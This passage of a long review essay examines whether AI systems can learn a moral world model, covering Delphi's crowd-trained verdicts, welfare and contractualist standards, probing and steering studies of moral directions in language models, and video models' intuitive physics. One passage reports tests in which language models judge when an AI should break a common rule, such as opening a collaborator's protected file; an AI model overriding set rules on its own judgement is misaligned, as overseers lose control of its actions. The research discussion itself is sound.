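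*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) reports evidence that adults under mental load judge more like young children, giving less weight to intentions and more to outcomes. Neither the moral grammar account nor dual-process theory fits this perfectly. If an automatic grammar identified intentions without effort, load should make little difference. Dual-process theory attributes concern for outcomes to the slow system, so load should weaken that concern. The simplest explanation is that people represent intentions but need effort to use them, and that a tired or distracted person relies on a description with fewer parts.

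How much intentions matter also varies between societies, and Barrett reports that some scholars consider this a major way in which cultures differ. Two communities could therefore agree on every cause, belief and intention in the tree for the man who gave a burglar the key by honest mistake, and still disagree about how much blame he deserves.

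## What a moral model would be right or wrong about

Premise 4 requires that a moral model be right or wrong about something, as a model of falling objects is. The comparison with physics is weakest here. People who disagree about whether a cup will fall can settle it by letting go of the cup, but two communities that agree on every fact about the man with the key can still disagree about how much to blame him, and going over the facts again won't help.

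A learner needs an error signal, a measurable difference between its prediction and the correct answer. In physics, if a model predicts that a tower will stand and it falls, the prediction was wrong. But nothing that happens after a burglar gets the key shows by itself that handing it over was wrong. Designers of a moral model must therefore choose a standard to train it against. The main candidates are people's actual judgements, effects on welfare, what those affected would agree to, and the reasons that hold up best after reflection.

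### People's actual judgements

The best-known attempt to train a model on people's judgements is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training a language model on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. Many of the situations came from an advice column and from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Delphi's error during training was the difference between its answer and the crowd's.

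On new examples from the same collection, Delphi matched the crowd 92.8 per cent of the time, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model of the period. It also handled some changes of context, judging it wrong to kill a bear, okay to kill one to save a child, and wrong to kill one to please a child. But it also judged genocide okay "if it creates jobs", and practising the drums okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors soon got it to give racist and sexist verdicts, and that the website added a disclaimer within days.

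The genocide verdict is an error even by the crowd's standard, so a better model trained on the same data could avoid it. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) objects to the standard itself. It describes a contest, reported by Francis Galton in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. It argues that treating morality the same way is a category error, because an ox has a single weight that anyone can check. Someone who believes in objective moral truth could reply that many moral judgements average out to that truth, as many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar average out to the real number. Jiang and colleagues mention this view but don't adopt it.

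Whether averaging helps depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Suppose each judge has the same chance of being wrong about a case, and the judges err independently.

| Chance that one judge is wrong | Chance that a majority of 3 is wrong | Chance that a majority of 101 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 2% |
| 60% | 65% | 98% |

Combining the judgments of a large crowd removes scattered mistakes but entrenches common ones (bottom row). Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. Someone can check a crowd's guess about an ox's weight by weighing the ox, but a moral model measured only against the crowd's judgments has zero error when it reproduces the crowd's prejudice exactly.

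### Effects on welfare

A designer could instead train a model to predict how an act changes people's lives, and to prefer acts that leave them better off overall. The error to reduce might be

$$L = \Big(\sum_i w_i\,\Delta \widehat{W}_i - \sum_i w_i\,\Delta W_i\Big)^2$$

where $\Delta W_i$ is how much better or worse off person $i$ ends up, $\Delta \widehat{W}_i$ is the model's prediction of this, and $w_i$ is the weight that person receives. This is the nearest moral equivalent of watching the cup fall. A learner that expects the resident not to miss his silver can find out that he does. Welfare also matters to nearly everyone. The philosopher Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, notes that all the major ethical traditions count harm and benefit as relevant, though only some utilitarians think nothing else matters.

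But nothing in $L$ corrects the weights. If the learner gives the resident a weight of zero, his losses produce no error, and if it gives everybody a weight of zero, $L$ is zero whatever happens. Levine and colleagues suggest equal weights as a reasonable default. Choosing that default is a moral decision the designers have to make before training. They also need a way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's, which some theorists think is impossible.

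Single outcomes can mislead as well. In one of Railton's examples, a brother and sister on holiday play Russian roulette for fun. Neither is hurt, and the shared secret makes them feel closer. Judged by its results, the game was a success. If each of them pulls the trigger once, with one bullet in six chambers, neither is shot 69 per cent of the time. To recognise the decision as reckless, a learner has to use its model to consider what else might have happened. But even a learner that predicted every outcome perfectly would approve of letting in the burglar who gains more from the silver than the resident loses, if it only compared total gains with total losses.

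### What those affected would agree to

Under the contractualism that Levine and colleagues defend, the right arrangement is one that everybody affected would freely join because it leaves each of them better off. Someone's refusal is therefore evidence that the model has got the arrangement wrong. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that forbids noise after ten at night, and a New Year's Eve party that all the neighbours have agreed to. An AI system that understands what the rule is for would let the party go on. If it has misjudged what a neighbour would accept, that neighbour's complaint will reveal the mistake.

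This works when someone can ask the people concerned. In many of the cases that need a moral model, nobody can ask them, and people cannot refuse an agreement that is only imagined. Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 such cases, including whether to open an unreachable research collaborator's protected file. In half of the cases, everyone would gain if the AI system broke a common rule. Models instructed to simulate a bargain got nearly everything right, while models told to apply rules did poorly on that half. But the researchers had set the correct answers by working out what an ideal bargain would produce. The experiment therefore shows that language models can apply contractualism, but it cannot show that contractualism is correct.

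Agreement also leaves out anyone who cannot bargain. Railton describes children in meat-eating families who refuse meat from about the age of six and give animal suffering as their reason. A pig has nothing to offer in a negotiation and no way to refuse. Designers could appoint a representative for it, but they would first have to decide that pigs count.

### Reasons that hold up after reflection

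The most demanding standard comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed collecting many people's judgements about cases and extracting the principles behind them. Jiang and colleagues modelled Delphi on this procedure. By 1971 Rawls had added that principles can also overrule judgements. A person moves back and forth, revising whichever is less well supported, until judgements and principles fit together in what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Under this standard, the error signal is a conflict between two verdicts or between a verdict and a principle.

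Railton has watched this happen in his ethics classes, where students vote anonymously on difficult cases. In one class, 82 per cent said that a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians even if it killed one person on a side walkway. Only 38 per cent said it should swerve if that killed its own passenger. Railton then asked where the students had imagined themselves, and 66 per cent said inside the car. When he repeated the question about the passenger, 57 per cent favoured swerving, and a week later 63 per cent did. Without learning any new facts about the case, the students had noticed that their answer depended on where they pictured themselves, which is a poor reason for letting five people die. These polls had fewer than 40 students and no experimental controls, but they illustrate how a judgement can turn out to be mistaken even though no event has contradicted it.

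Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi in a similar way. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, and counted an error whenever Delphi denied that a group had a right. This happened in 1.3 per cent of cases, most often for groups such as poor or homeless people. The rate fell to 0.68 per cent after further training on about 200,000 crowd answers, many of them about gender, race and other identities. Testing Delphi against the principle of equal rights revealed errors that comparing it with the original crowd might have missed.

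Reflection can still lead people to different moral views, and a perfectly consistent set of views may be cruel. A change of mind is not always an improvement. By the end of a term, more of Railton's students are willing to push the man off the footbridge (56 per cent in one class), but Railton says this does not show they are right.

### Can moral learning correct itself?

Railton's own account of moral learning comes closest to the proposal. He argues that people learn about right and wrong through the same general processes by which they learn about everything else. A rat in a maze forms one map of where things are relative to itself and another that stays the same wherever it goes. The second map lets it mentally try out routes it has never taken. Railton thinks children also map their social world in both ways. A child who currently benefits from an adult's favouritism should still take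 note of it, because the adult's favourite can change.

The result is what Railton calls a non-perspectival evaluative representation. It represents an act as bad *for the resident*, no matter who is looking, and empathy leads the learner to give that fact some weight in itself. Railton asks whether a learner's judgements are impartial, general, consistent, independent of authority, able to guide thought and action, and concerned with harm and benefit, without assuming that any one moral theory is true. By age three or four, children treat moral wrongs as more serious than breaches of social rules, and resist an adult's new rule if it would hurt someone.

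In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Railton doubts that developers should program ethical principles into a machine or align it with the preferences of the people around it, since children learn ethics in neither way. He suggests that a machine could instead start with curiosity and a cautious readiness to trust, watch people for many hours, and keep trying to predict what they will do next.

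This gives the learner plenty of errors to learn from, and some of them matter morally. Railton's students judged several variants of the trolley problem and said how they would feel about a roommate who had acted. In Beckon, someone gestures a man onto the track so that his body stops the train. In Wave, someone waves five workers to safety, but another man misreads the signal and steps into danger. In Bus, someone pushes a man onto a suicide bomber to save the passengers.

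| Case | Should act | Would trust the roommate more | Would trust the roommate less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 85% | 26% | 18% |
| Wave | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 0% | 78% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 79% |

A stored aversion to shoving people would not produce this pattern, since Beckon involves no force and Bus involves a lot. Railton suggests that the students were partly judging what sort of person would do such a thing. Studies he cites support their judgement, finding that people who would push the man off the footbridge tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy. Judgements about who deserves trust can therefore be tested, because someone who trusts the wrong person will sooner or later find out.

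Accurate prediction is not enough, though. A con artist may predict exactly how much his victim will suffer. Railton acknowledges that manipulative people can do well for a long time. He replies that they exploit a community of trust that people like them could never have built. This is a good argument for cooperation, but people can also cooperate in doing wrong, as slaveholders did.

The requirement of impartiality adds a test that prediction lacks, in which a learner swaps the people in a case and sees whether its verdict changes. If it approves when a stranger's house is open to burglars but not when its own is, it has found a mistake without outside help. On Railton's account, then, a learner gets error signals about facts, other minds and consistency, but not about how much a broken promise weighs against a benefit to somebody else. Whether a machine with such a model would act on it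 is a separate question.

### Opinion, past error and favouritism

One objection is that even a flawless Delphi would predict only what people *think* is right. Jiang and colleagues largely accept this, and compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues answer that a system that judges new cases is telling people what is right, whatever its makers intended. Both descriptions are accurate, because a forecast of moral opinion also serves as advice when someone follows it.

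The proposal can reply that judgements are evidence and not the target. Suppose that person $k$'s judgement of case $s$ is

$$j_k(s) = m(s) + b_k(s) + \varepsilon$$

where $m$ is the correct verdict, $b_k$ is that person's bias, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Averaging over many people removes $\varepsilon$ but leaves the average bias. To correct for that, a learner has to know when people tend to go wrong, for instance when they have missed a clue, stand to gain, or have never met anybody from the group they are judging. This is a reasonable way to handle ignorance and self-interest. It cannot handle a bias that everyone shares and no other test detects.

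Slavery shows how serious that limit might be. Talat and colleagues point out that Americans once widely accepted arguments for it. A Delphi trained in 1830 would have lost accuracy by judging it wrong. A structured learner would have done better because its model would have included what enslaved people wanted and suffered. A rule that protects everyone except enslaved people fails the test of swapping places, and they would never have agreed to it. Many defences of slavery also rested on false claims about what enslaved people were like, which evidence can refute. These points would have counted against the consensus in the learner's model, but none would have persuaded a slaveholder who accepted all the facts and did not care.

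Railton gives a more recent example. As gay people became more open about their lives, others realised that they already lived and worked alongside them, and a prejudice that had lasted for centuries weakened within decades. Railton regards this as learning, which implies that the new attitude is better. Wider experience of gay people caused the change, and this supports his description. The shift in opinion alone would not be enough evidence, since propaganda could produce a similar shift that made a society crueller.

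A learner that could have rejected the moral consensus of 1830 might also reject part of today's. Its developers would then have to decide whether it had made a discovery or malfunctioned. Talat and colleagues insist that people must be able to contest moral judgements. To allow that, the learner would have to give its reasons in a form others can dispute, unlike Delphi, whose short verdicts gave people very little to argue with.

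The remaining objection is that if infants favour those who resemble them, a machine that started with human priors might start with human favouritism. Railton thinks much group prejudice comes from experience instead. Implicit bias is not fully established until about age six, and it tends to favour high-status groups even among children who belong to low-status ones. A simple instinct to prefer one's own group would not produce this pattern. Working with members of other groups towards a shared goal also reduces the bias.

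For a machine, the problem lies in the data rather than in inborn priors. Delphi was more likely to deny rights to the poor than to most other groups. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe its crowdworkers as mainly educated, white and American. A broader sample would help, but designers could not simply remove all partiality, because most people think that parents should put their own children first, even though they think an employer should not favour his own race. The two cases differ in the reasons for the preference, so a learner that treats every preference for particular people as bias will misjudge the parents.

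### When cultures and theories disagree

Some disagreements call for one model that can be adjusted for local conventions. Delphi judged a kiss on the cheek to be a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam. Both judgements can follow from the same principle, since a polite person in either country avoids making others uncomfortable. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers could build in such differences by collecting judgements from particular countries or languages. The danger is that the model would also treat hostility to Roma people as acceptable wherever it is common.

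Moral theories can rank acts the same way and still disagree about which are acceptable. A utilitarian judges acts by total welfare, while a deontologist thinks that some acts are wrong even when they produce more of it. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out that both would rank killing four people as worse than killing one. They differ over whether killing the one is acceptable when it would save the four. Comparisons between answers don't capture this difference because they have no natural zero to separate acceptable acts from unacceptable ones.

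A system could therefore keep a separate model for each theory, act when they agree, and consult someone when they disagree. Combining the models into a single score is harder. Suppose the system is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian model that gives killing one to save four a score of +3, for the net lives saved. It is 1 per cent confident in a deontological model that scores any killing at −1,000. The weighted total is 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −7, so the combined score is against killing even though the system is almost certain of the theory that favours it. The result depends on the relative size of the units on the two scales, and neither theory specifies how to compare them.

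Other cases may have a range of reasonable answers. Railton mentions the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, with no strict rule for ranking them. If a promise to a friend conflicts with a stranger's moderate need, two decent people may choose differently. A model could accept either choice while ruling out others, such as breaking the promise for fun. A vote cannot set the boundaries of this range, since people can be unanimous and wrong, or divided because half of them are prejudiced. A designer would probably need settings for conventions and ranges for conflicts between duties, along with some limits that neither can override.

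### What different views of morality can accept

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whether or not anyone agrees with them. She can accept premise 4 as it stands, and has good reason to prefer a learner that can depart from the consensus. She still has to explain how judgements and reflection give the learner access to those truths. Some realists compare ethics to science, where researchers resolve conflicting data through better samples and better theories. This answer is weaker for ethics because there are fewer ways to check the results.

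An anti-realist denies that there are such truths, but can accept much of the proposal. Someone who opposes burglary but approves of handing over the key, because she missed the clue about the burglar, is mistaken by her own standards. So a model that worked out what people's commitments would imply if they knew the facts and removed the inconsistencies would differ from a model of what they happen to approve of. On this view, though, a consistent slaveholder who has all the facts right has not made an error. The anti-realist can still oppose him, and build a machine that opposes him, without claiming that the machine knows something he does not.

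Pluralists think there are several genuine values and no single correct way to rank them. They can accept that moral judgement has parts and that many verdicts are plainly wrong, but not that every case has one right answer or that a single score can combine all the others. They think the comparison with physics holds better for moral prohibitions than for moral recommendations.

All three can agree that people sometimes approve of things they should not, by some standard other than approval. This claim is weaker than premise 4 suggests, but it is enough to distinguish a moral model from a reward model. Someone who thinks that whatever most people now approve of is right cannot accept it, and would have to say that a Delphi trained in 1830 would have had nothing to correct.

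## Whether language models already hold structured moral representations

If people can approve of things they should not, there is something for a moral model to get right, and premise 5 is that an AI could acquire such a model. Language models are the obvious place to look for one, since their training data contains more moral argument than any person could read. Their answers alone cannot show whether they have one, because a shallow rule can also produce a right answer. Researchers have therefore begun to examine the activity inside these networks and, more recently, to change it and see whether the model's moral judgments change too.

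### How a probe reads a network

A language model passes text through a series of layers. After each layer, every word or piece of a word has a list of numbers, called an activation. In OLMo-2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, each list contains 2,048 numbers, so an activation is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Moving in a given direction in that space means raising or lowering the numbers in fixed proportions.

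A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. To build a moral probe, they run sentences with and without moral content through the model and record the activation $h$ for each. The probe then computes

$$P(\text{moral} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until moral sentences score high and the others low. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the weights were 2 and −1, and $b$ was 0. A sentence at (1.5, 1) would score 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, and one at (0.5, 3) would score −2, which gives 0.12. The score rises fastest along $w$, so $w$ is the probe's direction.

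A probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can separate almost any small set of sentences, so only its accuracy on new sentences is informative, and even that can mislead. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probes reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a classifier that used only which words occurred reached 86 per cent, which means much of what such a probe finds is vocabulary.

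A probe can detect information in a model's internal activity without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, researchers have to remove, add or swap part of that activity and measure the effect on the model's moral verdicts.

### One moral direction or several?

In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" in a language model's representations of sentences. Actions that people approve of lay towards one end and actions they condemn towards the other. A learner could have such a direction even if it only placed actions on a single scale from good to bad, without representing what makes them good or bad.

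Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for more structure than this, using categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to several innate concerns. The version used has six: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

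If all six directions coincided, the model would have only a general signal that a text is about morality. If they were at right angles to each other, they would represent six unrelated categories. A structured representation should fall in between, with directions that are distinct but partly aligned.

In OLMo-2 1B, the mean similarity was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. The mean for six probes of non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) was only 0.013. Results were similar in a version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and in a model of about the same size that uses only some of its parts for each word.

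The method paired each moral sentence with its own neutral counterpart, which removes a source of false similarity between concepts. When Reblitz-Richardson instead compared non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, their similarity rose to 0.53 because all the probes had learned to recognise that pool.

The non-moral comparison is still a weak test, because tense and topic have little to do with each other, whereas betrayal, cheating and cruelty are all bad things people do to one another. A comparison with six kinds of misfortune would have been a harder test. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part may be emotional charge and did not run the control that could rule this out.

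Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold social groups together, form another. The directions showed no sign of this division, but the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 significance threshold. There are only ten ways to split six categories into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have given p = 0.10. In OLMo-2 1B, the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth of the ten. Care was most often grouped with sanctity, perhaps because both concern protecting something vulnerable.

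The proposal does not depend on this particular theory, since a good moral model might divide the subject differently. It does need parts that combine, which makes the results on dilemmas more relevant. In one of the 300 dilemmas, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because the official procedure would mean hours more pain, so care conflicts with authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 possible conflicts and measured how much of its direction lay in the plane of its two component directions:

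$$S = \lVert \text{proj}_{A,B}\, \hat{w}_{\text{dilemma}} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{w}_{\text{dilemma}}$ is the dilemma's direction scaled to length 1, and $A$ and $B$ are the two categories in conflict. If a dilemma were only a mixture of its categories, $S$ would be 1. The average was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes formed by categories that were not part of the dilemma. The two categories are therefore present in the dilemma's direction, but they account for only about 12 per cent of it.

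Reblitz-Richardson interprets much of the rest as a representation of moral tension, but also suggests that the probes may have picked up a difference in style, since the dilemmas are short stories and the single-category sentences are plain statements. The probes also learned only to tell dilemmas from neutral text, so their results don't show how the model would resolve a dilemma.

These directions come from small samples of 32 training pairs per category and 16 per dilemma, but retraining on resampled pairs gave much the same directions in the middle and later layers. A bigger concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences from handwritten examples, so a probe might learn how that model writes about sanctity, for example, rather than the concept itself.

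A check on 30 independently written vignettes does little to remove this worry. Directions for the same category from the two sets of texts had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different categories within Reblitz-Richardson's set had a mean similarity of 0.41 by the same method. Some of the gap is due to noise, since each category had only five vignettes. But for now, the evidence for a family of related moral directions is much stronger than the evidence that any one of them is the direction for care.

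### Changing the activity and measuring the verdict

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It compared seven base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. For each of five moral categories, the researchers averaged a model's activations for about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, such as breaches of mere convention. They used the difference as the category's direction in the model's activations.

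Yu and colleagues then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had sorted by moral category. All five directions worked to some extent in all seven base models, so later training cannot have created them. Some effects were small, even with the best layer chosen for each. Further training changed the directions in ways that depended on the developer. It made care much easier to separate in one Llama model but made all five categories harder to separate in a Qwen model of similar size.

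To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Yu and colleagues changed the activation as the model answered a questionnaire about moral concerns:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction for a category and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the score for that category rose steadily as $\alpha$ increased and fell when they pushed the other way. Answers about political ideology and general values shifted too.

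Changing a model's activations along these directions can change its answers, but this does not show that the model normally relies on them. Answering a questionnaire about how much one values care is also different from judging a particular case.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, came closer to examining the mechanism inside the models. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Five people who did not know the purpose of the study rated the pairs. Of the 227 pairs that passed, 80 differed morally and 107 differed by another standard (prudence, manners, taste or evidence). The other 40 described better and worse things, such as harvests.

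Liga and colleagues tested attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on the worse phrase but replaced one head's output with its output from a run on the better phrase, then recorded how much the verdict changed. They did this for every head in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they picked the ten heads that had stood out most on an earlier set of moral pairs, so any heads that specialised in morality should have been among the ten.

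The ten heads did not specialise in morality. They contributed about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the other normative pairs (a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally", and 0.90 when it did not). Removing the heads' output reduced the preference for the better phrase by a median of 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on the other normative pairs. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

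These small models therefore seem to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut with largely the same components. Phrases about good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, engaged the ten heads about as much when the prompt did not contain "morally". However, when the models had to choose between two labelled options instead of completing a sentence with a word like "wrong", the heads clearly mattered in only about half of them.

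A classifier could tell which of the five standards a pair involved 83 per cent of the time from the output of the ten important heads, and it did just as well from the output of ten random heads. The information can be read almost everywhere in the model, including in places that hardly affect the verdict, so finding it in a given place does not show that the model uses it there.

In eight of the smaller models, Liga and colleagues found the direction associated with moral words and then removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight, this weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent and affected other verdicts less or not at all. In another test, they added the direction that separates moral phrases from other normative ones. This made the models more likely to call a matter moral when asked, but they gave lower evaluations of every kind of phrase.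 A direction that controls whether a model calls something moral is therefore a poor guide to what controls its judgement.

The study also shows how weak controls can mislead researchers. In a comparison with neutral sentences, 442 of the 512 attention heads in one model at first seemed to respond specifically to moral content. Liga and colleagues also examined "features", recurring patterns that a second network learned to identify in the model's activations. The supposedly moral features responded mostly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. They were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a real moral case.

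None of this refutes premise 5. A good moral model could use one general mechanism to weigh anything good or bad, as long as it receives the right facts. Liga and colleagues tested one such fact, who bears the consequences, using paired scenarios. In one scenario, a driver does not fasten a child's seatbelt, and in the other he does not fasten his own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the model distinguished more sharply between the safe and unsafe act when someone else was at risk. No combination showed the opposite effect. This is modest evidence that who suffers affects the verdict, though the components that the researchers had identified explained little of the effect.

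### When the structure appears during training

The Allen Institute for AI saved copies of OLMo-2 1B as it trained, so Reblitz-Richardson could check when different kinds of information became readable. The table covers the first 36,000 training steps. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier whose only input is which words occur.

| What the probe had to tell apart | Step at which accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Words alone |
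| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A morally loaded word and a neutral one | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive and negative sentiment | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Better and worse acts, depending on context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The rows follow the same order as the values in the last column, so the timing may only reflect how much the words reveal about the answer, rather than a development from moral words to moral understanding.

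In the third row's pairs, which come nearest to the case of the key, the main action stays the same and the context changes its moral value. In one pair, someone lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, someone gives his last loaf to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types of pair and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with the other three. In the fully trained model, the probe was right 85 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the classifier that saw only words. Most of this ability had appeared by about training step 9,000.

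Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model reads moral value from context, but some of the pairs may have a simpler explanation. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant words, and a network that has learned this could carry it over from one type of pair to the next without combining anything. The word-only classifier could not, because it has no information about what words mean. The pair about the loaf is harder to explain this way because its unpleasant word, "hungry", belongs to the better act. A test made up entirely of such pairs would be more convincing.

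The relations between categories also formed early. Reblitz-Richardson found that the six moral directions were almost unrelated before training, with a similarity of 0.06. Their similarity rose to 0.34 by step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29. Nobody had labelled the training text with moral categories. Together with Yu and colleagues' results on base models, this is good evidence that the categories can emerge from predicting text, without a built-in moral module or preference fine-tuning.

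Structured moral representations in a language model are weaker evidence that a learner can do without moral priors. The people who wrote its training text already had moral concepts, which led them to choose words such as "betrayed" and "innocent". The model can therefore inherit distinctions that it might never have discovered by watching people. The proposal allows for this, but the model will inherit people's prejudices in the same way.

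Accuracy can also hide differences in how well a model has learned something. Reblitz-Richardson gave copies of an early OLMo model extra training on fables, on Darwin, or on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Probes were then about equally accurate on all three, at 74 or 75 per cent. When Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations, the copy trained on bare statements tolerated roughly a quarter less noise before the probe failed. The difference from the copy trained on fables was only just statistically reliable. If the difference is real, training on bare statements produces a more fragile representation than training on fables.

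### What video models learn about objects

Video gives a cleaner test of whether structure can emerge from prediction, because a film of a rolling ball contains no human description of how balls behave. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a model from Meta with two main parts. An encoder turns video into activations, and a predictor fills in the activations for parts of the video that the researchers have hidden. Nothing in the design mentions objects. To measure the model's "surprise", the researchers showed it the start of a clip and compared its prediction with what came next:

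$$S = \lVert p(f(x_{\text{seen}})) - f(x_{\text{next}}) \rVert_1$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $p$ is the predictor. The test borrows its logic from infant studies. In a pair of clips, a ball might roll behind a screen and either reappear or vanish, and the model passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible clip.

V-JEPA got 98 per cent of pairs right on the IntPhys benchmark, while untrained networks were close to chance. Versions trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70 per cent. The model did well on tests of whether objects persist and keep their shape, but no better than untrained networks on tests of whether solid objects block one another or how they collide. Garrido and colleagues concluded that core knowledge does not have to be built in.

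*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, made the test harder by using realistic scenes with shadows, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Random guessing scores 50 per cent on both benchmarks.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59% | 54% |
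| People | not tested here | 96% |

A model that had learned that objects persist should still apply the principle when the lighting improves. Training on more naturalistic video did not help either. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three young children. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. In their tests, V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours of video, scored 52 per cent. Su and colleagues suggest that children may also need to move around and handle things, though 472 hours is far less than a child sees.

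Prediction error may itself be a poor measure. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, showed V-JEPA 2 a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a hole, where it either stopped at platform level or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the hole. The model's error was higher for stopping in both settings, so it depended on the ball's movement and not on whether anything supported the ball. As with the key, the same movement should be judged differently in different settings.

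By contrast, *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small model of a similar kind has consistently higher prediction error when an object jumps to a random place than when nothing odd happens. Hristov and colleagues also tested this model and found that a change of colour alone raised its error. Their probes of V-JEPA 2's activations distinguished possible from impossible events with 58 per cent accuracy, so the activations contain a little physical information that the model could use.

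Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, traced the failure to V-JEPA 2's predictor, which lost information about a hidden ball that the encoder retained. They hid a ball from the model and checked whether the predictor's output for the hidden region looked more like a scene with the ball or one without it. For a moving ball, the middle-sized of three versions favoured the ball's presence in 92 per cent of scenes at the moment of hiding and in none about a quarter of a second later. When a box closed over the ball, a probe could still read the contents of the box from the encoder's activations three seconds later. The same kind of probe found the ball in only 2 per cent of the predictor's outputs after half a second, and in none after that.

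Xie and Alanwar repaired the fault with little training. They trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on artificial scenes with boxes, and it went from almost never keeping the ball in memory to always doing so. The model's IntPhys score rose from 84 to 93 per cent, but training on scenes without boxes also raised the score and did not produce the same memory. The benchmark score therefore did not distinguish models that had learned that hidden things stay where they are from models that had not.

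These studies weaken Garrido and colleagues' conclusion without establishing the opposite. None of the later tests includes a model with objects built in, so it is unclear whether one would do better. The tests do show that what a model learns about hidden objects depends heavily on which parts of the video its designers hide during training. Depending on that choice, the model acted as if a moving ball had either vanished or stopped where it was last visible. Designers who leave out explicit priors may therefore still be choosing some through the training task.

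### From readable facts to verdicts

A moral world model would have to keep track of facts about the man at the door, as V-JEPA 2 fails to do for the ball. If a story mentions early on that he lives in the house, the model has to retain that fact, connect it with the key, and base its verdict on it. Probes show that language models already contain much of the information needed, including what kind of concern a case raises and who will suffer. They cannot show that a model uses this information to reach its verdict.

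In a more direct experiment, researchers would find the activity that distinguishes a resident from a burglar, copy it from one story into the other, and see whether the verdict on handing over the key reverses. The verdict on an unrelated act in the same story, such as tripping a passer-by, should stay the same. Liga and colleagues copied the output of whole attention heads, and Yu and colleagues shifted broad concerns such as care, but neither isolated a single morally relevant fact in this way.

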